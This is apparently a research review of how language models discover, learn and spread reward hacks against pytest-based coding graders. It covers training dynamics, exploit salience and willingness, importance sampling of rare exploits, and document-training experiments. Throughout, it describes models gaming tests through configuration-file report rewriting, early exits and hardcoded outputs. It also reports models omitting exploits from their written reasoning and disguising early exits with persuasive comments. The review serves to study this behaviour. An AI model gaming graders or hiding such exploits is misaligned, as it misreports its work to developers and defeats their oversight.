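A different update rule removes the rich-get-richer effect. The natural gradient scales each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, instead of how far it moves the parameters. In the softmax model this cancels the factor $p_i$, and each logit moves at the rate $r_i - J$. The log-odds between two behaviours then change at the rate of their reward difference, which is zero for A and B. After training time *t* the policy is

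$$p_i(t)\;\propto\;p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$$

This is the KL-penalised optimum with *t* in place of 1/β. So the average path of unpenalised training under the natural gradient passes through the optimal policies for weaker and weaker penalties, and the odds between A and B stay at 100 to 1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) claims more than its results support. The abstract describes collapse as inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm, and attributes it to log-odds that change linearly with the reward difference. That linear rule holds for natural gradient ascent, under which equally rewarded outcomes don't separate on average. The paper's theorem is about plain gradient ascent on a softmax policy, where the log-odds change at the rate $p_i a_i - p_j a_j$. Here *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* is its reward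 minus the average. In an experiment on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite a bonus for randomness, which supports the claim for GRPO but not for every algorithm.

Language-model training matches neither rule exactly, because its optimiser usually rescales each parameter's update and each parameter affects many responses at once. But under both rules, if A starts out more common than B and earns the same reward, the average update never makes B more common than A. The rules differ in whether A's lead grows, and therefore in how common B still is if the developers later block A.

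### Theory of how the starting model limits exploration

A more sophisticated algorithm than GRPO might search for C deliberately instead of relying on chance to sample it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how much this could help. The paper discusses finding good answers, such as new proofs, but its mathematics uses only the reward the algorithm receives, so it applies equally to exploits.

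They count two costs separately, the responses that an algorithm samples and the rewards that it asks for. The target is the KL-penalised optimum π*, and the measure of difficulty is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response above its starting value:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

At β = 0.1, the coefficient for A alone is about 100, roughly the number of rollouts needed to see A once. For B alone it is about 6,900. For C alone it is only about 22,000, because the coefficient cannot exceed exp(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy at this β uses C in only 0.2% of attempts, so an algorithm that never finds C loses almost nothing. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy uses C in 98% of attempts, and the coefficient rises to about 9.8 million.

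Their lower bound applies to linear softmax policies, in which the model multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here φ is a list of *d* features of the prompt and response, and θ is the list of weights that training adjusts. The assumptions are as follows:

- The weights range over the unit ball, and the features have length at most 1.
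- π* belongs to this class of policies, and the rewards of two responses to a prompt differ by at most 1.
- The coverage coefficient is at most *M*, and there are at most *Y* possible responses.

Suppose an algorithm comes close to the optimum with high probability on every problem that meets these conditions. Foster and colleagues prove that it must either ask for at least *Y*/8 rewards or draw a number of samples that is at least a constant times

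$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; M\right\}$$

Collecting *Y*/8 rewards means grading an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from every policy in the class. The proof needs only one prompt, with a single rewarded response that is unknown to the algorithm and that the starting model rarely gives. The algorithm can either search for weights that make this response likely, which takes effort exponential in the number of features, or keep sampling the starting model until the response appears.

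Better exploration can still reduce the number of responses that need grading. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, collects rewards mainly for responses whose features differ enough from those it has already seen. The number of rewards it needs doesn't depend on coverage, but the number of samples grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. For exploits, this adds little protection or danger beyond what the table implies, because the harness can easily grade every rollout and GRPO uses a grade for each one anyway.

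Foster and colleagues have a more hopeful result for responses built token by token. Suppose an exploit takes 23 choices in a row, and the starting model gets each one right half the time. The whole exploit then has a probability of about 1 in 8.4 million, although no single choice is rare. Their second algorithm needs an amount of computation that depends on the probability of the rarest single choice instead of the whole response. It has to be able to restart from partial responses, and the optimal policy must itself be a linear softmax policy at each token. GRPO as described so far samples whole responses from the prompt, so it doesn't have this advantage.

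All this takes the starting model as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how next-token prediction produces its probabilities. They define the coverage profile of a trained model π̂, relative to the distribution π of its training data, as the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least *N* times less likely under the model:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

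They prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their main theorem assumes that *n* independent prompt–response pairs come from a distribution that some model in the class Π matches exactly, and that training finds the model that makes those pairs most likely. For *N* of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, Cov_N is then at most

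$$\frac{1}{\ln N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\ln \mathcal N(\Pi,\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}+\frac{\ln \mathcal N(\Pi,c\ln N)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where *c* is a constant and 𝒩(Π, ε) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within ε in log-probability. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, so a larger sampling budget makes up for some errors in the model's probabilities. The second allows for behaviour that the data happened to leave out.

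That second term matters most for a rare exploit. Chen and colleagues give the example of data containing only 0s and 1s. If 1s make up a share *p* of the source and the sample has fewer than about 1/*p* items, there is a good chance that the sample contains no 1s, and the trained model then gives them probability zero. For a share of 1 in 10 million and a sample of a million, that chance is about 90%. The coverage profile is still excellent, because it averages over all the data and 1s are a tiny part of it. Good coverage of a corpus therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can produce a particular obscure trick in it. But real language models generalise between related texts, so they seldom give a behaviour missing from the data a probability of exactly zero.

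Overall prediction quality is also a poor guide to what a model can reach. In Chen and colleagues' graph-reasoning experiment, the KL divergence from the data kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. They caution that their proof that coverage is necessary applies to Best-of-*N*, and that nobody knows the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning, which changes the model as it samples.

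### Learning one exploit can raise another

The softmax model gives each behaviour its own logit, as though nothing learned on one prompt or from one exploit carried over to another. A simple calculation shows that this can't be right for language models. The overwriting environment in *SimHack* has 992 problems. With 64 problems per step, each comes up about once every 15 steps and gets 16 rollouts each time. If the model had to discover exploit B separately on each problem, the first example on a given problem would take about 9,700 steps to appear. *SimHack*'s 325 runs averaged only about 230 steps, yet *SimHack* reports that a model showing little hacking at first can discover an exploit and rapidly amplify it.

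Their simulator includes this carry-over. It tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other rollouts on every prompt, and rollouts on one prompt can change the probabilities on all the others. The researchers estimated these effects from recorded runs and used them to rank prompts by how much reinforcing a hack on each one raised hacking on the others. In this setting, hacking did not always begin earlier when its starting rate was higher, but it tended to begin earlier with more rollouts per prompt, which is consistent with the discovery formula.

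Different exploits can share parameters too. Suppose A, B and C share one logit for whatever makes the model interfere with the tests at all, and training can change only that logit. Reinforcing A then raises all three in proportion. By the time exploits make up nearly every attempt, B has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and C from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100,000. C would then appear about once every 100 steps instead of once every 9,800. If the developers then repaired the harness against A and B, the model could well find C, which it would probably have missed without A and B. If each exploit also had its own logit, A would outgrow the others as before, and C would gain less.

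Carry-over may even let the rarer of two behaviours come to dominate training. In *SimHack*'s other environment, which rewards any program that passes the examples shown in the prompt, many of the rollouts that passed only those examples were incorrect programs. Clear hardcoding was much rarer, but it eventually dominated training. This is probably because an incorrect program that happens to pass is specific to its own problem, so reinforcing it teaches the model little about the next one, while hardcoding works wherever the examples are visible. The three prompts with the strongest estimated effect on others all produced hardcoding or similar shortcuts. The starting rate that matters may therefore be that of a method the model can reuse across problems, and counting the passing programs on each problem separately would not measure it.

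## Knowing an exploit, thinking of it and being willing to use it

Two models can use an exploit equally rarely for different reasons. One may never have come across pytest's configuration files. The other may be able to explain the exploit but not think of it while solving a problem, or it may think of it and still solve the problem honestly. The phrase "the model knows the hack" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

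| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The model can describe the exploit | With no task to solve, ask how a program could cheat the grader, or whether a given program cheats |
| It can carry the exploit out | Tell it to use the exploit, then run its submission |
| The exploit occurs to it (salience) | Allow any method that passes, name no exploit, and count which ones appear in its reasoning and code |
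| It is willing to use the exploit | Pick an exploit it can carry out, mention it without recommending or forbidding it, and count how often the model uses it |

When a model uses an exploit deliberately, three of these properties multiply to give the starting rate:

$$\text{starting rate} = P(\text{occurs to it}) \times P(\text{tries it, if it occurs}) \times P(\text{works, if tried})$$

If a model thinks of an exploit in 1 attempt in 1,000, tries it 1 time in 10 when it does, and succeeds in half of those tries, the starting rate of successful exploits is 1 in 20,000 attempts. Being able to describe the exploit affects this rate only if it raises one of those three probabilities.

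The gap between describing an exploit and carrying it out is clearest for report rewriting. Hu and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to use the configuration-file exploit, and it rarely produced one that worked. When they instructed Gemma-3-12B to use the early exit, the exploit appeared in about the same share of its passing solutions as in those of a Gemma model that had learned it in training. An early exit takes one line, whereas the configuration file needs the right hook and the right code inside it. Reluctance could also explain part of Qwen's result, so a capability test should check whether the model tried the exploit in the attempts that failed.

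A model can describe the same exploit differently depending on how it is asked. Hu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B six two-option questions, each about whether a mechanism was a reward hack or a legitimate technique, and sampled each question 48 times. The model still identified the mechanisms as reward hacks after reinforcement learning with a prompt that called such hacks misaligned. But when the researchers asked about a solution the model was considering, it often described the same mechanism as a way to prevent reward hacking.

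Salience and willingness are the hardest pair to separate, because a model that never uses an exploit may have thought of it without mentioning it in its reasoning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, compared a model's written reasoning with its answers to direct questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B against a pytest harness with the same three loopholes. Then they showed the model finished submissions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how it got past the grader. About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain in these answers were missing from its written reasoning. However, it is much easier to recognize an exploit in a finished submission than to think of it from a coding problem, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had silently thought of the exploit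 while coding.

In the same experiment, Beigi and colleagues replaced the leaky grader with a correct one partway through training. The share of submissions that used an exploit fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's score on the direct questions barely changed. After 80 steps they brought the leaky grader back, and exploits reached 25% of submissions within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Training had suppressed the exploits without removing the knowledge, though the direct questions cannot show whether the model had become less likely to think of an exploit or less willing to use one.

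### Passing through an honest mistake

A model can also earn an exploit's reward without having any of the four properties. EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker tests whether a submission solves the problem. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the flawed checker's score and the secure checker's score. In an early version of the dataset, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that passed because the flawed checker had too few tests.

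Another of EleutherAI's checkers automatically passes tests that take longer than 100 milliseconds, because it treats the delay as a resource problem. A model could pass by stalling deliberately or by happening to write a slow program. EleutherAI left this exploit and hardcoding out of its main analyses because both often arose from poor code. A training algorithm can't exclude accidental passes in this way, and it reinforces them as strongly as deliberate ones.

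A model may also mistake an exploit for a real solution. Beigi and colleagues tracked how a model reasoned about a fixed set of exploiting submissions as training went on. The share it treated as correct solutions fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%. A model that returns an object that compares equal to everything because it believes this satisfies the task is using an exploit, but this is weak evidence that it is willing to cheat.

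*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives two reasons to think the hacks it records in games are deliberate. Some models acknowledge a rule in their reasoning before breaking it, and a model that hacks once in a run almost always hacks again. The acknowledgment is stronger evidence than the repetition. Repetition makes a chance slip unlikely, but a model that misunderstood the rules would also keep making the same mistake.

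### What document training changes before reinforcement learning

Golechha and colleagues tested several of these properties in models that had been trained on documents about the exploits but had not yet begun reinforcement learning. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight reasoning models. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models named one of the three exploits in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for the corresponding base models. This is a demanding test of whether models can describe the exploits, because a model could know all three and answer with other examples.

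The researchers then gave the models coding problems in an environment with the same loopholes. When the prompt did not describe the exploits, document-trained models used them very rarely, and base models never did. Most of the document-trained models needed some encouragement to use them at all. The knowledge therefore affected the models' code only slightly. The base models' true rate may not have been zero, however, since a limited sample can miss a rare exploit.

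Mild encouragement in the prompt widened the gap between document-trained and base models, which makes sense if encouragement makes models more willing to use exploits but only those that can recall an exploit can act on it. When the prompt described the exploits, the document-trained Olmo models generally tried them no more often than their base models, so the documents seem to have given them information that a prompt could provide equally well. The document-trained GPT-OSS models did use the described exploits more often than their base models, so their documents must have changed something else, perhaps skill or willingness. Yet in later reinforcement learning without hints, the Olmo models learned to exploit the harness and the GPT-OSS models did not.

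### Models shown a colleague's exploit

A model shown code that contains an exploit has little need to think of the exploit itself, so whether it uses the exploit depends mainly on its capability and willingness. Hu and colleagues told each target model that it was an engineer on a team with a shared library of past solutions. They showed it three, five or ten submissions to other problems, each labelled as having passed the automated grader, and asked it to solve a new problem. The submissions came from two models that had learned exploits in training, a Qwen model that mainly used the configuration file and a Gemma model that mainly used the early exit. The target models had not been through this training and received no feedback on their answers.

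The table gives the share of submissions that were confirmed exploits when the target saw ten examples, averaged over three runs on 163 problems. The examples in the last column contain a disguised form of the early exit.

| Target model | Configuration file | Early exit | Disguised early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 59.8% |
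| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Models usually copied the configuration file more often when given more examples. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 51.5% with three examples to 84.9% with ten. A submission counts toward these rates only if it fails the strict evaluator, so one that copies the file and also solves the problem does not count. This lowers the rates for models that solve many of the problems.

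GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same low rates, and the table can't show whether either model lacks the ability to use exploits or the willingness. Other experiments in the paper show that both can use them. When the Qwen model gave Llama a plan to follow instead of sample code, Llama used an exploit on 16.0% of problems in a single attempt. The researchers also let the targets revise failed solutions for up to eight rounds, using pytest's error output. GPT-5.5 then used an exploit in 24.9% of the cases where its first attempt had failed. This isn't directly comparable with its 0.4% first-attempt rate, because it covers only those harder problems and allows several tries, but it does show that the low rate wasn't due to inability.

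Willingness therefore depends on the situation as well as the model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks, also found more hacking on harder tasks. Telling models not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. The models' ranking also changed between benchmarks. Of four models compared, glm-5.2 hacked most often on *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* but least often on *ImpossibleBench*, where the tests contradict the task. On *EvilGenie*, all four hacked in at most 2% of cases. A single willingness score for each model would not show most of this variation.

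Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread further because it looks like test infrastructure that a programmer might reasonably reuse across projects. The early exit looks unrelated to the problem, and the Gemma model usually made it the entire body of its solution. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of examples came from different models, and the share containing an exploit may have differed between them. The targets' prompt also included the fact that pytest automatically loads any extra files they create, which hints at the configuration file.

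To test this directly, the researchers could have one model write both sets of examples, with the same number of exploits in each. They would put the early exit in a separate file labelled as test set-up, and add a comment to the configuration file saying that it turns failures into passes. If appearance explains the difference, targets should copy the early exit more often and the configuration file less often. The researchers could also ask each target, in a separate conversation, what the configuration file does. If a target correctly identifies the file as cheating but still copies it, it has not simply mistaken the file for infrastructure.

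The disguised early exit is a partial test. Hu and colleagues had one copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro learn from the Gemma model's submissions, a second copy learn from the first copy's submissions, and so on for six generations. They used problems that Gemini solved in at most half of its attempts. Later copies placed the early exit inside otherwise normal code and justified it in increasingly persuasive comments. When the sixth generation supplied the examples, Qwen3-235B's rate rose from 15.6% to 87.1%, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 18.6% to 43.8%.

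How an exploit is presented therefore matters a great deal for some models. It is still unclear which part of the presentation matters, because the normal-looking code and the justifications were introduced together, and a stronger model wrote both. The disguise also did not close the gap for every target, since Claude Opus 4.7 still copied the configuration file about twice as often.

### Asking a model to look for exploits

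EleutherAI's attempts to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning show how much a prompt can affect whether models learn to use exploits. The researchers mainly used the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. Every problem description contained a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the loophole. The team varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts, but learning stayed slow without an explicit request to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward.

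To find out why, EleutherAI finetuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded in about 35% of cases, so they were about equally capable of exploiting the checkers. When the prompt did not ask, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time, but Qwen did so less than 5% of the time. Finetuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, although in a few cases they found an exploit only after finetuning.

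EleutherAI attributes the difference to Qwen's propensity to exploit, which it suspects changes slowly in training. Propensity here covers both salience (whether the model thinks of an exploit) and willingness to use it. A request to look for exploits draws the model's attention to them and also gives it permission to use them, so comparing prompts with and without the request cannot separate the two. A prompt that pointed out the loophole neutrally would help separate them. If Qwen's exploit rate then rose to match that of GPT-OSS, the difference would be mainly due to salience. If the rate stayed low, willingness would be the better explanation.

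### Estimating exploit rates too low to count

Researchers can use importance sampling to estimate the rate of an exploit that is too rare to count in ordinary rollouts. They sample from a different distribution in which the exploit is common, then weight each result to correct for the change.

For a language model, the distribution can be over the opening words of its reasoning. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model under study begins with opening *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that a second source produces it. If *E* is the event that the finished response is an exploit, then

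$$P(E)=\sum_y p(y)\,P(E\mid y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,P(E\mid y)$$

Researchers can therefore draw *m* openings from the second source, let the model finish each one, and compute

$$\hat P(E)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if response *i* is an exploit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model begins with "I could bypass the tests" once in a million attempts, and exploits in half of those cases. The second source produces that opening 1 time in 10. Out of 100 draws from the second source, about 10 have the opening and 5 lead to an exploit. Each of those 5 gets a weight of one millionth divided by one tenth, or 1 in 100,000. Adding the five weights and dividing by 100 gives 1 in 2 million, which equals the model's rate of exploits that begin with this opening. Estimating that rate by sampling directly from the model would have taken millions of attempts.

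Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the same principle to search for inputs that make small models produce a particular token. They warned that the method is likely to fail when examples of the rare behaviour are hard to find. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had more success estimating how often models give harmful answers to harmful requests. They matched direct estimates with 10–20 times fewer samples, for instance measuring rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their second source of samples was the original model with its internal activations shifted towards harmful answers. They kept it close to the original by mixing the two models' predictions, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.

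EleutherAI applied importance sampling to exploits in four steps:

1. Finetune GPT-OSS 20B on one set of exploits and save copies as it learns. These checkpoints are the models whose exploit rates the researchers want to estimate.
2. Finetune another copy, the donor, on different exploits, using examples that go straight from the question to the exploiting code with no reasoning.
3. Let the donor reason before it answers. Because the finetuning did not touch the reasoning directly, the donor should still sound like the original model while steering towards exploits.
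4. Place the first few words of the donor's reasoning at the start of each checkpoint's own reasoning, let the checkpoint finish, and weight any exploits as above.

The donor's openings worked better for this purpose than the alternatives. With five-word openings, the first checkpoint exploited 4.1% of the time when the donor had written them and 0.5% of the time when Claude had. It also assigned a much higher probability to the donor's words. However, the estimates were far too low early in training. The measured rates below come from sampling the checkpoints directly.

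| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The measured rate at checkpoint 1 comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but no plausible error in that count would explain a 100,000-fold difference. The impossible estimate of 140% shows how much a few large weights can distort the result.

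The failure comes from how the early exploits arose. Most followed ordinary reasoning and looked accidental, and some models may have taken a disguised hint as part of the specification and followed it. The donor's openings, however, tended to introduce the idea of exploiting the checker at once. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 observed exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44 the share was 16.7%, and the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. The absence of such words doesn't prove that an exploit was accidental, because written reasoning can leave things out, but either way the donor's openings did not lead to these exploits.

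In the worked example, suppose the model also exploits by accident in 1 attempt in 3,000, after ordinary openings that the second source almost never produces. A sample of 100 will probably contain none of these openings, so the estimate will still be 1 in 2 million, nearly 700 times too low. The formula is correct on average over unlimited samples, but that average depends on draws too rare to appear in a practical sample.

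Such an error could make a reachable exploit look unreachable. A run of five million rollouts would be expected to contain 0.015 exploits at the rate estimated for checkpoint 1, but about 1,450 at the measured rate. The estimates were closer to the measured rates for four complicated exploits that never appeared in direct samples before checkpoint 25, perhaps because a model rarely produces these by accident. At that checkpoint, the estimate was 0.081% and the measured rate was 0.099%. However, estimates for all kinds of exploit improved at around the same time.

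The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Ranking exploit types by their trend over the first few checkpoints put every type that later passed a 10% rate above every type that did not. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that EleutherAI had never trained on exploits. The result shows that the method can detect when a model is learning to exploit, but barely tests whether it can predict which exploits that model will learn.

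## Reinforcement learning after documents that explain how exploits work

Researchers can test whether prior knowledge of exploits affects training by giving a model that knowledge, then running reinforcement learning with a grader that the exploits can fool. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this design in November 2025, using Anthropic's production training environments and synthetic documents about three pytest exploits. Other researchers have no access to those environments or to Claude's parameters, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open-weight models and public tools. Two more groups have since run their own versions. In all three experiments, models trained on documents about reward hacking went on to learn exploits, but it is harder to establish that the documents were the cause.

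### Olmo learned the exploits and GPT-OSS did not

Golechha and colleagues trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on their roughly 70,000 documents about the three exploits. They trained each model for two passes over the documents, with no ordinary text mixed in, and then for two passes over 100,000 instruction-tuning examples. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning twice for each model, with different random seeds.

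The researchers first used an easier set of programming problems. Exploits appeared more consistently after they switched to harder ones, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. They trained the model using DAPO with no KL penalty. The prompt did not describe the exploits or encourage the model to look for any.

Both Olmo models learned to exploit the harness on both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did on either seed. The researchers also trained all four models with a prompt that described the exploits but asked the model not to use them. They did this without first training on documents, at three KL penalty strengths including zero, and also did it after document training because of a misconfiguration.

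| Model | Documents only | Prompt only | Documents and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Learned on both seeds | Learned, but not with zero penalty | Learned |
| Olmo 3 32B | Learned on both seeds | Learned, though one run later lost the habit | Learned |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Did not learn | Learned | Learned |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Did not learn | Learned, but not consistently | Learned |

Documents alone were enough for Olmo only after Golechha and colleagues encouraged exploration. They used larger groups than in the prompted runs and raised DAPO's upper clipping limit, which controls how far an update can usefully raise the probability of a sampled token. Larger groups give each problem more chances to produce an exploit, and a higher limit lets an update raise the exploit's probability further when it appears. In the earlier calculation with a limit of 20%, an exploit took about six times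 as long to reach 1 rollout in 100 as it took to appear once. A limit of 30% would reduce this to about 4.3 times.

The documents were also undiluted and came late in training, which favoured learning. The experiment shows that Olmo can learn these exploits from documents under these conditions, but not how much ordinary writing about pytest would have the same effect.

The table shows that, with no KL penalty, Olmo 3 7B learned the exploits after document training but not when the prompt described them. This is only weak evidence that documents work better than a prompt, because the prompted run had smaller groups, a lower clipping limit and an instruction not to use the exploits. It also began from Olmo's released instruction-tuned model, which had been trained differently. The prompted run's failure to learn the exploits may also be unstable. A reader reproducing the work reported that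 Olmo 3 7B reached a 100% exploit rate after 300 steps without a penalty, and the researchers replied that a different environment or different settings could well produce this.

### Why the documents were not enough for GPT-OSS

The GPT-OSS result is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a model will learn to use a rewarded exploit it knows about. The document-trained GPT-OSS models knew the exploits, since they could name them when asked about reward hacking. They were also able to use them, because both models learned to do so once the prompt included descriptions of the exploits, even though the prompt also included a request not to use them.

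Other experiments give no sign that GPT-OSS is unusually reluctant to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) notes that the 20-billion-parameter model already reward hacks often on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of single-turn tasks. EleutherAI found that finetuning GPT-OSS models on some exploits made them use others more often, whether or not the prompt asked for exploits.

Low salience is a more likely explanation. A description in the prompt puts the exploit in the model's context during every rollout. Without that description, the GPT-OSS runs may have sampled too few exploits for training to reinforce them.

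The experiment can't confirm this, because the two families also received the documents at different stages. The Olmo models were base models, so they learned to behave as assistants after they had learned about the exploits. OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models, so they had settled ways of approaching a coding problem before document training began. GPT-OSS may also have solved more of the problems without exploits, which would have reduced the advantage of using one.

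Training Olmo's released instruction-tuned models on the same documents would help distinguish between these explanations. If those models also failed to learn the exploits without a description in the prompt, when the documents were added in training would probably matter more than the model family. If they learned the exploits as readily as before, something particular to GPT-OSS would be the better explanation.

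Two seeds per model is also a small sample for a negative result. In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw the reward collapse to nearly zero before the model learned to exploit the harness a second time, so whether a run counts as having learned the exploit can depend on when it stops.

### Faster learning when the prompt already describes the exploits

In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Arun Jose and Julian Stastny report that document training made a model learn exploits sooner. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on their half-synthetic mixture of documents, then ran GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct program fails these tests, so the model has to exploit the harness to earn the reward. The environment allows two exploits, the early exit and hardcoding.

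Reinforcement learning lasted only 24 steps, with a batch size of four. After document training, nearly every run was exploiting the tests within 10–15 steps. Without the documents, the same model learned to exploit them more slowly and in a smaller share of runs. In both conditions, the runs that learned to exploit the tests reached an exploit rate of about 100% by the end.

New knowledge can't be the whole cause, because the system prompt in both conditions described the two exploits and gave a worked example of each. The short training time also suggests that the exploits were fairly common from the start. If each of the four problems in a step received 64 rollouts, ten steps would produce 2,560 rollouts. An exploit with a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 would not appear at all in about three out of four runs of that length.

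Jose and Stastny attribute the faster learning to a combination of factual knowledge and positive framing. The framing probably mattered more, because their documents present reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in a specification, and the full example in the paper discusses a boat-racing game and hospital waiting times without mentioning early exits or hardcoded tests. Jose and Stastny suggest that a corpus about the specific exploits in their environment might have had a stronger effect on the model's later behaviour.

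Permission to use exploits can make a model learn them sooner, even when its knowledge of them stays the same. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B with six versions of a prompt that described the exploits. The model learned to exploit the harness under every version, but soonest when the prompt asked it to do so. Hu and colleagues tested five versions on each of four models and found that prohibitions delayed and reduced exploits but didn't prevent them. All versions described the same exploits, so these differences came from the instruction about whether to use them.

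Jose and Stastny also trained Llama on about 19,000 documents that associate reward hacking with consequentialist ethics. Comparing when that model, the original model and the approving model start using exploits would help explain the speed-up. If the consequentialist documents led the model to start as early as the approving ones did, familiarity with the subject would explain the speed-up better than approval. If they had little effect, approval would be the more likely cause.

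### Four models trained on the same documents

Hu and colleagues used the same document set and training recipe for four base models: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained each model on 46,695 documents for two epochs and kept the rest of the set for validation. They then instruction-tuned each model and ran 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard competition problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 discouraged the model from moving away from its starting point.

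Although the prompt did not mention reward hacking, the pass rate under the leaky harness rose above the rate under the strict evaluator in all four models. The three exploits in the documents accounted for most of the gap. The models did not all favour the same exploit, and they differed in how often their written reasoning, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8, openly described what the code was doing.

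| Model | Favoured exploit | Exploits described openly in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Early exit | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Early exit | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Report rewriting, through the configuration file | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Early exit, learned later and used less often | 69.8% |

The models' reasoning is of limited help in tracing an exploit back to the documents. When the Qwen models write that a configuration file will force the tests to pass, they show that they understand the exploit, but not where they learned about it. Gemma and Llama almost always write reasoning that reveals nothing about the exploit, and then submit an early exit. Their reasoning would look the same whether they were recalling a document or had just learned to produce a certain line of code.

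The documents are unlikely to be the only source of the exploits in these runs, because the Qwen models also hardcoded expected outputs. None of the seven facts behind the documents describes this technique, although one condemns trivial outputs that pass the tests.

### Controls with only one stage of training

If the documents supplied the knowledge of exploits and reinforcement learning turned it into a habit, exploits should be rare when either stage is missing. Hu and colleagues made two controls each for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, one with reinforcement learning but not the documents and one with the documents but not reinforcement learning.

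The main results for these controls come from the copying experiment rather than from exploit rates during training. The experiment used the models as sources of examples and measured how often the models that saw those examples submitted exploits. The rates below are for two models that saw ten submissions from each version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Training of the Qwen model | Exploits by Claude Opus 4.7 | Exploits by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
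|---|---|---|
| Documents and reinforcement learning | 84.9% | 76.5% |
| Documents only | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All 14 models tested had a copying rate of 0.0% when the examples came from a Qwen or Gemma model with reinforcement learning only. This doesn't prove that the examples contained no exploits, because some models hardly ever copy them. But Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro readily copied the configuration file when it appeared in examples from the fully trained Qwen model. If many of the reinforcement-learning-only examples had contained a working configuration file, these two would probably have copied some of them.

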